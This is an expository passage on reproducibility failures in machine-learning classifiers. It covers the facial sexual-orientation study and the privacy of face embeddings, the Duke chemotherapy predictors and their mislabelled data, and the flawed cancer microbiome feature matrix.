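*Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) provides stronger evidence that presentation matters. Its author, Dawei Wang, is not the Wang of the original study. Dawei Wang masked photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and a classifier still did significantly better than chance. It also did so using only the average brightness of red, green and blue. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

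Kosinski and Wang cite both Leuner and Dawei Wang as successful replications. Both results support the claim that self-chosen photographs reveal something about orientation, but neither supports the claim about bone structure. Kosinski and Wang's best evidence for bone structure is that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC above 0.70 for men and above 0.60 for women, and an outline is hard to change by grooming. Leuner found a different pattern, in which the eyes were the best predictor for women and the outline was the worst. The camera angle also changes the outline.

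Kosinski later described the evidence more cautiously, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) that this research concerns images of faces, which also reflect self-presentation, picture quality and head position. The privacy warning in the 2018 paper doesn't depend on which explanation is right. As he and Wang point out, people choose much of their grooming unconsciously, so a classifier that relies on it can still expose them.

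### Why the vectors can't decide

Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers drops by two units if a man's jaw is slightly narrower, and by the same amount if he holds the camera slightly higher. In one imaginary population, gay men have narrower jaws and everyone holds the camera level. In another, everyone's jaw is the same width and gay men hold the camera higher. Both populations produce the same numbers and labels, so the regression's weights and AUC are identical. No calculation on the released table could show which population it came from.

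Kosinski and Wang argue that VGG-Face mostly removes this problem because its developers trained it to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should ignore passing details such as pose. However, the vectors that networks of this kind produce keep a good deal of information about the picture. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016) describes using them to predict which way a head was turned and whether the picture was a photograph or a frame of video. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that hair colour and contrast affect the vectors too. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues report that a simple classifier using only VGG-Face's output could tell smiling from neutral faces 92% of the time.

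In real vectors, pose and bone structure probably leave partly different traces, so it may be possible to separate them. A researcher could run other photographs with known camera angles through VGG-Face, learn how a high camera changes the vector, and then estimate the angle for each row in the archive. This requires the 4,096 numbers to be in their original order. If "reordered" means that Wang and Kosinski scrambled the positions within each vector, the estimates would be meaningless. Outsiders could still retrain the regression and reproduce the published score, because column order doesn't affect a regression, but they would lose one of the few tests of what the score means.

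Even with the order intact, this method could only rule out habits that somebody had thought to measure. Photographs taken with the same camera, lighting and expression for everyone would be a much better test, but they would require a new study.

### Do feature matrices protect privacy?

Anonymity matters a great deal here because every row in the archive carries a label for sexual orientation. Leuner notes that at least eight countries punish homosexual acts with death. Face vectors are made for recognising people, even though no human reader could recognise a face in a list of 4,096 numbers. Someone with an unaltered vector and a photograph of its suspected owner can run the photograph through the same network and compare the resulting vector with the original, without needing any picture from the dataset.

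Researchers can also turn vectors back into faces. Early attempts, around 2018, gave blurred pictures. Newer ones use image generators that can already draw a realistic face from a vector of one particular type. The attacker only has to train a small program that translates the stolen vector into that type, using any collection of faces and access to the network that made the vector. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, tested how often the rebuilt faces passed as the original person in four other recognition systems:

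- Against two ordinary recognition networks, the average success rates were 84% and 77%.
- Against four networks designed to protect privacy, they were between 68% and 84%.
- With less than 30% of the vector's numbers, about a third of the faces still passed one of the systems.
- Two methods that scramble the vector itself cut the success rate to 16% or less on three of the four systems. A third scrambling method, which the team ran with the same secret setting for everybody, protected people much less.

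The test was lenient, because Han and his colleagues set each system to accept one stranger in a hundred. A face that passes may resemble the person fairly well but not closely enough to pick them out of a large crowd. Resemblance was also limited in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), where a generator built for faces produced pictures that scored only 0.24 to 0.28 for similarity to the original, with 1 being a perfect match. The researchers judged this well short of a genuine match, though their own method kept visible traits such as glasses and beards. Those traits may be enough for a neighbour or relative to recognise someone they already suspect is in the data.

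Keeping the network secret protects identities less than it used to. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a single system on vectors from five networks and used it on vectors from seven others. The system recovered the right identity much more often than earlier methods did.

None of these teams attacked vectors like those in Wang and Kosinski's archive, which are longer, come from an older network and include added noise. Their results are a reason for caution about feature matrices in general, but they do not prove that anyone can identify the people in this one. It is unclear how well the noise protects those people. Wang and Kosinski expected it to change their results only minimally, so it must leave most of the pattern in the vectors intact, possibly enough to recognise a face. Stronger noise would have made the archive less useful for checking the paper.

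## The Duke University predictors of response to chemotherapy

Outsiders can identify the samples in an unlabeled feature matrix if its numbers come from public data. In 2006 researchers at Duke University in North Carolina published classifiers meant to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. A year later they posted the matrix behind one of them, with no names on its rows or columns. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, identified every row by matching the numbers to a public database, and found that many of the labels were wrong. By then Duke was already using classifiers of this kind to choose treatments for cancer patients.

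### From cell lines to patients

The Duke group, led by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, described its method in *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics*, published in *Nature Medicine* in late 2006. The classifiers learned from cancer cells grown in the laboratory instead of from patients. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) keeps a standard panel of such cells, the NCI60, with lines from nine kinds of tumour, and publishes how each line reacts to every chemotherapy drug in use. Other researchers had measured the cells' gene activity with microarrays, chips that record how active thousands of genes are in one sample. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, describe how the Duke group combined the two:

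1. Choose the cell lines that the drug harms most (sensitive) and least (resistant). For doxorubicin, a common drug also sold as Adriamycin, there were 12 of one and 10 of the other.
2. Select the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a model on those genes. Duke's software condensed them into a few weighted averages and fitted a regression that gave the probability that a sample was sensitive.
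4. Measure the same genes in a patient's tumour and let the model predict whether the drug will work.

Potti and his colleagues reported success with seven drugs. Doctors at MD Anderson wanted to use the method, so Baggerly and Coombes tried to repeat it using the public data on drug reactions and gene measurements. The model they built for the drug docetaxel separated the cell lines well but did not separate the patients who had responded from those who had not, so they needed to know exactly what Duke had done.

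### Names shifted by one row

They first asked which cell lines Duke had used. Baggerly (2009), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, shows the reply, a large spreadsheet whose heading contained drug names, zeros and ones but no cell lines. The first row of numbers began with 41.671947 and 21.820335, and a public NCI file lists exactly those values for the same gene in the cell lines SF-539 and SNB-75. By matching numbers in this way, they identified the cell lines for six of the seven drugs.

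Duke had also posted its software. With the right cell lines, it exactly reproduced the published heatmaps for those six drugs. (A heatmap is a coloured grid with one row per gene and one column per sample.) The published lists of genes, however, did not match. For the drug fluorouracil, part of the comparison looked like this:

| Duke's published list | Baggerly and Coombes's own calculation |
|---|---|
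| 1881_at | 1882_g_at |
| 31321_at | 31322_at |
| 31725_s_at | 31726_at |
| 32307_r_at | 32308_r_at |

Each of Duke's entries is one row too early in the chip's table of genes. The software takes a table of numbers with a heading and a separate list of gene names without one. If someone leaves a heading on the list, every name moves down a row and is matched with the next gene's numbers, which produces this shift.

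Shifted gene names don't affect the predictions, because the model uses the numbers and not the names. But biologists rely on the names to judge whether a predictor makes sense. After Baggerly and Coombes corrected the shift, the docetaxel list of 50 genes still included 19 that the software had not selected. Fourteen of the 19 were consecutive entries in another team's published list of genes that separated responders from non-responders among the same patients Duke had used as its test set. The other five were the genes that the Duke paper had used to explain the biology.

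### The doxorubicin file

The test set for doxorubicin contained 122 samples from leukaemia patients. According to the Duke paper, 23 were sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The samples came from an earlier study of a closely related drug by Holleman and colleagues, which had almost the reverse proportions, with 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Coombes, Baggerly and a colleague pointed this out in a letter that *Nature Medicine* published in November 2007, and suggested that someone had reversed the labels. Potti and Nevins replied that the labels were accurate and referred readers to their website for details.

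Baggerly and Coombes analyzed a file from the website with 144 columns and 8,958 rows. Of the columns, 22 were for the cell lines used in training and 122 were for the test samples. The columns were labeled only as sensitive or resistant, with no sample names, and the rows had no gene names.

The 122 test columns contained 23 samples labelled sensitive and 99 labelled resistant, as in the paper, so this was the right file.

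Duke's numbers did not match the public ones directly. After some experimenting, the outside analysts found that Duke had taken logarithms, rescaled each gene to the same average and spread, reversed the logarithms and rounded to two decimal places, so they processed the public data in the same way.

To identify the genes in the unnamed rows, they arranged the public data for 22 cell lines in the order shown in Duke's published heatmap. Then they compared the 22 training numbers in each row with the 22 numbers for every one of the 12,558 genes in the public table, about 112 million comparisons. All 8,958 rows had a perfect match. Rows this long would practically never match perfectly if the columns were in the wrong order, so the matches identified the cell lines as well as the genes.

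**Checking the training labels.** One of the 12 cell lines marked "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant". The file's training labels were the reverse of those in a list that Duke later posted.

They compared every pair of columns and treated a correlation above 0.9999 as a duplicate. The 122 test columns contained only 84 distinct samples. Of these, 60 appeared once, 14 twice, 6 three times and 4 four times. Columns 32, 66, 89 and 117 were the same sample, marked sensitive in column 32 and resistant in the other three. A classifier gives identical columns the same answer, so it must get at least one of these four wrong.

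Reversed labels are more dangerous than ordinary mistakes because they reverse the order in which a score ranks patients. A classifier with an AUC of 0.9 on reversed labels has an AUC of 0.1 on the correct ones. It would look excellent in a paper, but in a clinic it would recommend the drug mainly to patients who would not benefit.

### A correction with the same faults

In August 2008 the Duke group reported in a correction that 27 of the 122 samples were repeats and that it had redone the analysis with the 95 unique ones. The group replaced the file with a list of 95 sample names, each marked sensitive or resistant. The list contained no measurements, but the names made it easier to check. Only 80 of the names were distinct, and six samples were marked both sensitive and resistant.

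With names, Baggerly and Coombes could look up how Holleman and colleagues had classified each sample:

| Duke's label | Sensitive in the source study | Intermediate | Resistant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Resistant | 29 | 10 | 22 | 61 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 48 | 10 | 22 | 80 |

Duke had marked at least 29 of the 48 sensitive samples as resistant. All 22 resistant samples were labelled correctly, so the labels in this list were not simply reversed. Duke also could not have produced these labels by setting a stricter cut-off, because some samples it called resistant had reacted to lower doses of the drug than some it called sensitive.

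### The other predictors

The same team published a predictor for cisplatin in 2007. Baggerly and Coombes had to infer which cell lines it came from, so they guessed two groups, ran Duke's software on them, and counted how many genes in the output were on the published list. They then changed one cell line at a time, keeping whichever change raised the count most. After they allowed for the one-row shift, the count rose from 30 to 41 of the 45 genes in two steps, and the resulting heatmap was identical to the published one. The four missing genes were the DNA-repair genes that the paper had highlighted as a biological reason to trust the predictor, and the chips used in the study did not measure two of them.

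Most patients receive several drugs at once, so Duke also combined its predictors. For four drugs the rule was

*P* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₄ − *P*₁*P*₂*P*₃*P*₄

where *P*₁ to *P*₄ are the probabilities that a tumour is sensitive to each drug. With only two drugs, adding the probabilities and subtracting their product gives the chance that at least one works, if the drugs act independently. With four, the formula is wrong. If each probability is 0.5, it gives 1.94, while the correct answer is 0.94. All of Duke's results came out above 1, so the team set the highest patient to 1 and the lowest to 0 and spread the others between them. A later paper, which claimed to validate the approach, used two further rules for two other combinations.

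That later paper compared breast cancer patients on two treatments. The laboratory had processed each treatment group's samples on a different scanner, so nobody could separate the effects of treatment from those of the scanner. The paper's best single result was an AUC of 0.943 for cyclophosphamide, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they approximated the calculation. Cyclophosphamide does not act directly on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form, so the cell lines could not have shown which tumours were sensitive to it.

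A 2009 paper on temozolomide illustrated its predictor with the heatmap for cisplatin. The paper's gene list matched neither the cisplatin results nor the new heatmap the team supplied as a correction.

Baggerly and Coombes also traced how Duke had labelled the cell lines over time in 12 papers, files and figures. For every drug that appeared in more than one of them, the sensitive and resistant groups had changed places at least once. The labels for paclitaxel were reversed in a 2006 paper's heatmap and correct in a 2008 paper's heatmap, yet both papers reported that the predictions for paclitaxel agreed with patients' responses. If the heatmaps showed the labels that the model used, at least one of those results must be wrong. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, it did no better than chance.

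### Three years of letters

Potti and Nevins dismissed most of the errors as clerical and said that they did not affect the predictors. They replied that others who used Duke's methods got Duke's results. Baggerly and Coombes objected that nobody can disprove such a claim when the methods are not fully described. Potti and Nevins also cited two new papers as evidence that the approach had worked again, but these were the cisplatin study and the study of combined drugs.

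The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the official account of the affair, records that the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* refused a letter about the cisplatin paper in 2007. In 2008 *Nature Medicine* refused a second letter about the original method, and *Lancet Oncology* refused one about combined drugs. Baggerly and Coombes learned in the summer of 2009 that clinical trials were under way, and that September they published their analysis in a statistics journal, the *Annals of Applied Statistics*.

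### The trials

Three trials at Duke used the predictors to decide which drugs patients received:

| Patients | Predictors | Enrolled | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 47 | Eli Lilly, Duke, NCI |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | 24 | Eli Lilly, Duke |
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | 56 | US Department of Defense |

The total is 127, though Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, puts it at 117. A fourth trial, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, enrolled four patients.

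The first lung cancer patients joined the trials in June 2007, four months before the cisplatin paper appeared. Duke had tested the cisplatin predictor on ovarian cancer but not on lung tumours. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti wrote that using the pemetrexed predictor to sort patients was "probably a little bit premature". Five months earlier, Duke had opened a trial that did so. Baggerly and Coombes had found that this predictor's sensitive and resistant labels were reversed in the published heatmap, so if the method had worked, it might have assigned patients to the wrong drug. All the drugs in the trials were standard treatments, which Duke's ethics board had cited as a reason to consider the risk small.

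Duke stopped enrolment in October 2009, after the 2009 paper and a warning from the NCI, which had found other problems in a proposed trial. The university hired two outside statisticians as reviewers. During their review, the Duke group posted new data on 59 ovarian tumour samples that it had used to test the cisplatin predictor. The samples came from a public collection of 153, so Baggerly could check them against the originals. Of the 59, 43 had the wrong sample label and the other 16 matched nothing because the genes were mislabelled. He reported this to Duke, but Nevins asked the university not to show the report to the reviewers. Its leaders agreed because they thought the report might bias the reviewers.

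The reviewers concluded that the predictors were "scientifically valid", but wrote that they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the results. They believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed predictor. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010 and treated the review as confidential. The review became public that spring through a freedom-of-information request to the NCI.

Scrutiny of the trials resumed in July 2010, when a specialist newsletter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Within days, 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the predictors, and Duke suspended the trials again. In October, Duke found that several of the data sets used to test the cisplatin predictor were corrupt. It therefore closed two of the trials in November, the month Potti resigned, and the third in February 2011.

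### Altered data

The NCI had meanwhile obtained the data and code for the cisplatin predictor, could not reproduce the results, and asked Duke for the original measurements. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found them, and they differed from the drug responses that the team had supplied to the NCI. The predictions matched the supplied figures but not the original ones.

Another case involved 133 breast cancer patients treated at MD Anderson. The source data and Duke's version both had 34 patients who responded and 99 who did not, but Duke's version had 24 labels reversed, 12 in each direction. A confusion matrix built from the false labels would have had the right number of patients in each row, and the scores calculated from it would have passed any consistency test. Only a patient-by-patient comparison with the source could reveal the change. The predictor seemed to work only with the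 false labels.

In 2015 the federal Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services' notice, *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), states that he had altered data sets to make predictors look more accurate. The altered data included these 24 labels, 46 of 89 labels for a predictor of lung cancer recurrence, and the cisplatin data given to the NCI. A grant application had also claimed that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug when only four had enrolled and none had responded. The notice lists nine retracted papers. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to five years of supervision for any federally funded health research he did. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) points out that the finding did not address the university's own responsibility.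 By then Duke had settled at least 11 lawsuits from patients, according to Baggerly.

Despite the finding, some of the errors may have been accidental. The one-row shift did not benefit Duke, and Baggerly and Coombes had seen similar mistakes in other laboratories. In 2009 they reported errors but did not allege fraud. They could tell from the posted files that a label was wrong, but not why it was wrong.

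### What made detection possible, and what it cost

Baggerly and Coombes succeeded because the Duke group had built its predictors from public data and had posted its software and some exact numbers. The unnamed rows and columns did not stop them because the original values were available elsewhere. Without the public cell-line data, they could still have found the duplicate samples and their conflicting labels in the doxorubicin file, but not the reversed training labels. From the published accuracy alone, a reader could have noticed only that the counts of 23 and 99 did not match 94 and 28.

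Outsiders could check much less when Duke had used its own data. The altered drug reactions in the cisplatin data came from Duke's own experiments, and finding the discrepancy took a Duke employee with access to the original records. The group seems to have published nothing on the vinorelbine predictor, which also guided treatment, so outsiders had nothing to check.

Checking the Duke predictors took more than 1,500 hours, according to Coombes and Baggerly (2012), and most of that time went into finding out what Duke had done. A speaker on a 2010 podcast from the journal *Clinical Chemistry* said that no peer reviewer would have time for a similar check. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) posted the data and code for their own paper, *Reproducibility of Chemopredictors from Cell Lines*, and the whole analysis reruns in about seven and a half minutes on a laptop. The problem extended beyond Duke,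 since a survey of 18 microarray papers found 10 that nobody could reproduce even in principle.

### The 2012 report and the 2013 criteria

In July 2010 Duke and the NCI asked the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, to work out how to prevent a repeat. Its 2012 report covers "omics" tests, which combine many molecular measurements from one patient, such as the activity of hundreds of genes. The Institute of Medicine recommends that developers:

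- confirm a test on samples that played no part in building it, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes;
- place the data in a database that someone else manages, and make the code and the full procedure permanently available;
- lock the procedure before validating it, and validate it again if they change anything after a clinical trial has begun;
- validate the test in a certified clinical laboratory and consult the Food and Drug Administration before using it on patients.

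The report also recommends that journals and funders require the data and code, and that universities name an official to handle serious criticism of their research.

The Duke predictors show why a classifier should be fixed before it is tested. The 2006 paper used one cut-off for breast tumours and another for ovarian tumours, so it did not test the same fixed classifier on both. If the team chose the cut-offs after seeing the patients' outcomes, it tuned the classifier on the test set.

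The NCI turned the report's principles into a checklist of 30 criteria for trials in which an omics test guides treatment. McShane, Cavenagh and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*, published it in *Nature*. Lisa McShane, the NCI statistician who led the work, had also spent months examining Duke's predictors. Several criteria correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

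| Criterion | The problem at Duke |
|---|---|
| 11. Check the data for errors | Reversed, duplicated and conflicting labels |
| 12. Look for effects of laboratory batches and equipment | One treatment group measured on a different scanner |
| 14. Lock the whole procedure, including cut-offs, and use the same version that earlier tests evaluated | Different cut-offs for different tumours |
| 15. Confirm that the predictor can handle one patient at a time | Four-drug scores that depended on the highest and lowest patients in the group |
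| 18. Check that validation was truly blinded | Nevins called the study of combined drugs blinded, but some of its co-authors said it was not |
| 19. Search for published doubts and resolve them | The breast cancer trial opened five months after the critical letter in *Nature Medicine* |

Locking the model would not have been enough on its own, because a classifier that never changes still gets a false score if someone alters the labels it is tested against. Blinding helps, provided that someone other than the developers holds the true outcomes until the predictions are in. The Institute of Medicine also wants data and code to be public, while McShane and colleagues ask only that researchers be ready to supply them when the NCI reviews a proposed trial. Under that rule, an outsider like Baggerly might still have no data or code to check.

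The criteria are binding only for trials that the NCI supports, although McShane and colleagues encourage other funders and journals to adopt them. The NCI sponsored one of the three trials at Duke.

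## The cancer microbiome classifiers and their faulty feature matrix

Baggerly and Coombes could correct many of Duke's labels because the original measurements were public. In a later case, the measurements were wrong. In 2020 a team led from the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that nearly every type of cancer has its own mixture of microbes, and that a classifier can identify the cancer from traces of microbial DNA. The team published its code and its feature matrix, both before and after normalisation. Critics used those files to show that the classifiers scored well even on entries where the team had counted no microbes. By then other researchers had used the matrix in at least a dozen studies.

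### From tumour samples to a table of microbes

A few microbes are known causes of cancer, such as the human papillomavirus (HPV) in the cervix and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, looked for many more in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection of genetic data from patients with 33 types of cancer. A sequencing machine reads DNA or RNA in short fragments called reads. It also picks up fragments from any microbes in the sample, so data collected to study human genes may contain microbial reads too. The team's method had six steps:

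1. They took the reads that TCGA's software had failed to match to the human genome.
2. A program called Kraken compared these reads with almost 60,000 genomes of bacteria, viruses and other microbes. It looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters.
3. They counted the reads for each genus, a group of closely related species. This gave a matrix of 17,625 samples by 1,993 genera, or about 35 million counts.
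4. They removed genera that looked like laboratory contamination. The strictest version discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data.
5. They normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories.
6. For each cancer, they trained a classifier to distinguish it from all the others, using gradient boosting, which adds up the answers of many small decision trees.

The team found a distinctive signature for 32 of the 33 cancers. Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Accuracy means little for a rare cancer, as it did for preterm births, because a classifier that never answered "adrenal" would be correct for 99.4% of the primary tumours. Other results were harder to dismiss. Microbial DNA in the blood seemed to identify 20 types of cancer, and in a separate test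 the team distinguished 100 cancer patients from 69 healthy people using blood plasma alone. These results suggested that a blood test for cancer was possible, and the study was key to the founding of a start-up called Micronoma, according to Retraction Watch.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

The first warning was in the team's published lists of the genera that mattered most to each classifier. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that the top genus for bladder cancer was *Leucothrix*, which lives mainly on seaweed, and the top one for prostate cancer was *Ignicoccus*, which lives in hot vents on the ocean floor. The top feature for adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp. Gihawi and his colleagues did not consider implausible organisms a fatal flaw on their own, but these led them to look more closely. One of them, Steven Salzberg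 of Johns Hopkins University, runs a laboratory that helped develop Kraken.

They downloaded the original reads for 1,255 samples of bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer. When they compared the supposedly non-human reads with a newer, complete human genome, they found between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample, on average. Poore and colleagues had compared these reads with a database that left out the human genome but included thousands of draft bacterial genomes, some of which contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Human reads could therefore be matched to bacteria.

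The effect on the counts was enormous. These are the three most abundant genera in the published matrix for 156 bladder samples, with the recount by Gihawi and colleagues:

| Genus | Average reads per sample, published matrix | Average reads per sample, recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, they studied one bladder tumour for which the matrix listed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and the recount found only one. They built a database from all the *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts, and ran the tumour's leftover reads against it. Kraken labelled 1,434,287 pairs of reads as *Streptococcus*, but 98.1% of those reads matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the same database, the number fell to 10,792 pairs.

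Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the recount to 4,550 of the samples that Poore and colleagues had used. Among entries with at least ten reads in either count, half of the published values were at least 56 times too high. Ge and colleagues also object to the use of RNA samples, which made up 13,285 of the 18,116 samples that Poore's team first examined, according to the review *Machine learning*. TCGA's RNA method captures molecules with a long tail that human messenger RNA has and bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacterial RNA in those samples is almost certainly contamination.

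### How a zero can become informative

Different hospitals collected the TCGA tumours and different centres sequenced them, so some of the variation between samples is technical. Poore and colleagues tried to remove it with a two-step normalisation. *Gene-Microbiome Co-expression Networks in Colon Cancer*, one of the studies that reused the matrix, summarises the steps. First, voom converts each count into a logarithm of counts per million. Then supervised normalisation estimates how much technical factors such as the sequencing centre contribute to each value and removes that part.

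Voom turns a count *r* into

value = log₂((*r* + 0.5) / (*L* + 1) × 1,000,000)

where *L* is the total number of reads counted in the sample. The 0.5 is needed because zero has no logarithm. As a result, the value for an absent microbe depends on how many other reads the sample has:

| Sample | Reads of the microbe, *r* | All counted reads, *L* | Value after voom |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cancer A | 0 | 1 million | about −1 |
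| From cancer B | 0 | 4 million | about −3 |

If every sample of cancer A had about a million counted reads and every sample of cancer B about four million, a classifier could separate the two perfectly by checking whether a microbe's normalised value was above −2, even if the microbe was absent from every sample. This is only an illustration, because nobody has established exactly how the published values arose. Gihawi and colleagues write that they do not know precisely where the normalisation went wrong.

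Both the raw and normalised matrices were public, so outsiders could compare them. In the raw matrix, only one of 17,625 samples had any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, and it had two. In the normalised matrix, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the value 3.078874655 for this virus, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low or lower. Classifying every sample at or below that value as adrenal would find 90% of the adrenal tumours with 77 false alarms, even though none of the tumours contained the virus.

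The same thing happened in head and neck cancer. All 906 samples had zero reads of the virus *Mulikevirus*. After normalisation, 38 of the 70 normal tissue samples had the value 3.07584214 and another 18 had 3.07585718, while nearly all the tumours had higher values. The differences were tiny, but a decision tree can split on any consistent difference.

The voom formula alone can't account for these numbers. It gives two samples with no reads of a microbe the same value only if their totals are the same, and 71 adrenal tumours are very unlikely to have all had identical totals. Something in the later processing probably contributed. Zhu and colleagues blame the uneven spread of cancers over sequencing centres. Ten types, including adrenal cancer, were sequenced only at the University of North Carolina, so a correction for the centre also shifts every sample of those ten cancers. This correction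 could not separate the ten from one another, but a correction for the hospital could if a hospital had supplied mostly one kind of tumour.

A more direct route would be to give the normalisation procedure the cancer types. *Exogenous Sequences in Tumors and Immune Cells (Exotic)* describes a different project that did this, treating cancer type as a biological difference to preserve. Anyone who then tested a cancer-type classifier on those values would be using data that the correct labels had helped to shape. Poore and colleagues say they did not use cancer type in this way.

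### The all-zero experiment

Four suspicious genera could be isolated accidents, so Gihawi and colleagues tested how well classifiers could do on such values alone. The idea resembles the test in which Vandewiele and colleagues trained on random points, where there was nothing to learn:

1. They kept only genera that appeared in fewer than 50 samples, then removed every sample with a read from any of them. This left 16,567 samples and 170 genera, with a zero in every cell.
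2. They narrowed this to the 12,803 primary tumours and to the 66 genera that were also in the strictest version of the normalised matrix.
3. They replaced each of the roughly 845,000 zeros with the value that Poore and colleagues had published for that cell after normalisation.
4. They ran the original code to train a classifier for each of 32 cancers.

No classifier could have told any two tumours apart using the zeros themselves. Classifiers using the normalised values had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90. Their AUC was at least as high as in the original study for 14 of the 32 cancers. Of the tumours that one classifier labelled glioblastoma, a brain cancer, 92% were glioblastomas.

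Austin and Korem, two of the researchers who later helped to defend the original study, dispute what this proves. In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025), they argue that a normalised zero can legitimately contain information about the rest of the sample. They show this with a simpler method, which divides each value by the geometric mean of its own sample before taking the logarithm. The method uses no labels and no other samples, so it cannot leak information from either. They simulated 100 samples, 50 positive and 50 negative, gave the positive ones a higher geometric mean, and added an empty column. After the transformation, the empty column was about −9.8 in the positive samples and −6.8 in the negative ones, and it separated them perfectly. They then applied the method to the four genera that Gihawi and colleagues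 had highlighted. Three became associated with the cancer in question, but the fourth, *Mulikevirus*, did not. For one of the three, *Nitrospira*, they also found a difference in the raw data.

So informative zeros do not, by themselves, prove leakage. Gihawi and colleagues called their raw data "information-free", but that phrase does not describe the normalised values on which they trained. This does little to support the original claim, because if the values reflected the rest of the sample, they reflected raw counts that were mostly human DNA. Austin and Korem do not assess the accuracy of the counts, and say that they are not validating the study or its normalisation. Their method, like voom, also gives each sample its own value, so it does not explain why 71 tumours shared one number to nine decimal places.

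### Which checks needed the original reads

Critics could do a good deal with the public files, but only the original reads could reveal the first error.

| Check | Material it required |
|---|---|
| Spotting seaweed bacteria and shrimp viruses | Published lists of each classifier's top genera |
| Finding zeros that had become distinctive values | Raw and normalised matrices |
| The all-zero experiment | Both matrices and the code |
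| Showing that the "bacterial" reads were human | The reads, which TCGA releases only to approved researchers because DNA can identify a patient |

A count of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads is arithmetically possible, so a reader with only the matrix could suspect it but not correct it. Identifying the second error required both versions of the matrix. With only the normalised version, an outsider might have noticed that 71 adrenal tumours had the same value, but could not have known that the value was originally zero.

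Publishing the code did not help reveal the errors either. They had entered the matrix before the classifiers were trained, so rerunning the code on the published matrix would have reproduced high scores. In the preterm-birth studies, by contrast, the high scores came from leakage and disappeared when the same steps were run in the right order.

In their critique, Gihawi and colleagues report 21,074,259 zero and 14,071,985 non-zero entries in the raw matrix. Anyone with a calculator can check that these add up to exactly 17,626 × 1,994, one row and one column more than the matrix has. They probably counted the row of genus names and the column of sample names as non-zero entries. This doesn't change the result that 60% of the entries were zero.

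### The 2024 defence

The original team replied in February 2024. Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, made four main arguments. (Sepich-Poore is the Poore of the 2020 paper.)

The critics used tools that did not exist in 2020, including the complete human genome. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't affect whether the counts were right. In later work, the team itself had already cut the share of TCGA reads it considered microbial from 2.5% to 0.08% by using a newer human genome and stricter filtering. Zhu and colleagues also note that the standard Kraken database includes the human genome, so leaving it out was avoidable.

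**The share of contaminated genomes in a database is a poor guide to the number of false matches.** Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequences in 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. When they removed all 145 affected genera, the classifiers did about as well as before. But Ge and colleagues explain that the contamination usually consists of short sequences that the human genome repeats a great many times, so one contaminated bacterial genome can match hundreds of thousands of human reads.

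The defence also includes a simulation of the team's second counting method, which had produced a separate matrix. In the simulation, only about 30 in every million human reads matched a microbe. The bladder samples averaged about 300 million reads each, so at that rate a sample would yield some 9,000 false microbial reads. By comparison, the 20 most common genera in the recount of the bladder samples averaged between 10 and 447 reads each.

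Sepich-Poore and colleagues split the samples by sequencing centre and, within each centre, trained separate classifiers on raw and normalised counts. The AUCs were equivalent and the classifiers relied on similar genera, so the team concludes that normalisation did not create the signal. They concede that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about cancer type, because the centres and hospitals had supplied different mixes of cancers.

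This is their best argument against the second error, but it doesn't show where the signal in the raw counts came from. If one hospital supplied only kidney tumours and another only lung tumours, and each had different bacteria on its gloves and in its reagents, the raw counts would distinguish kidney from lung cancer even if no microbes had lived in either tumour.

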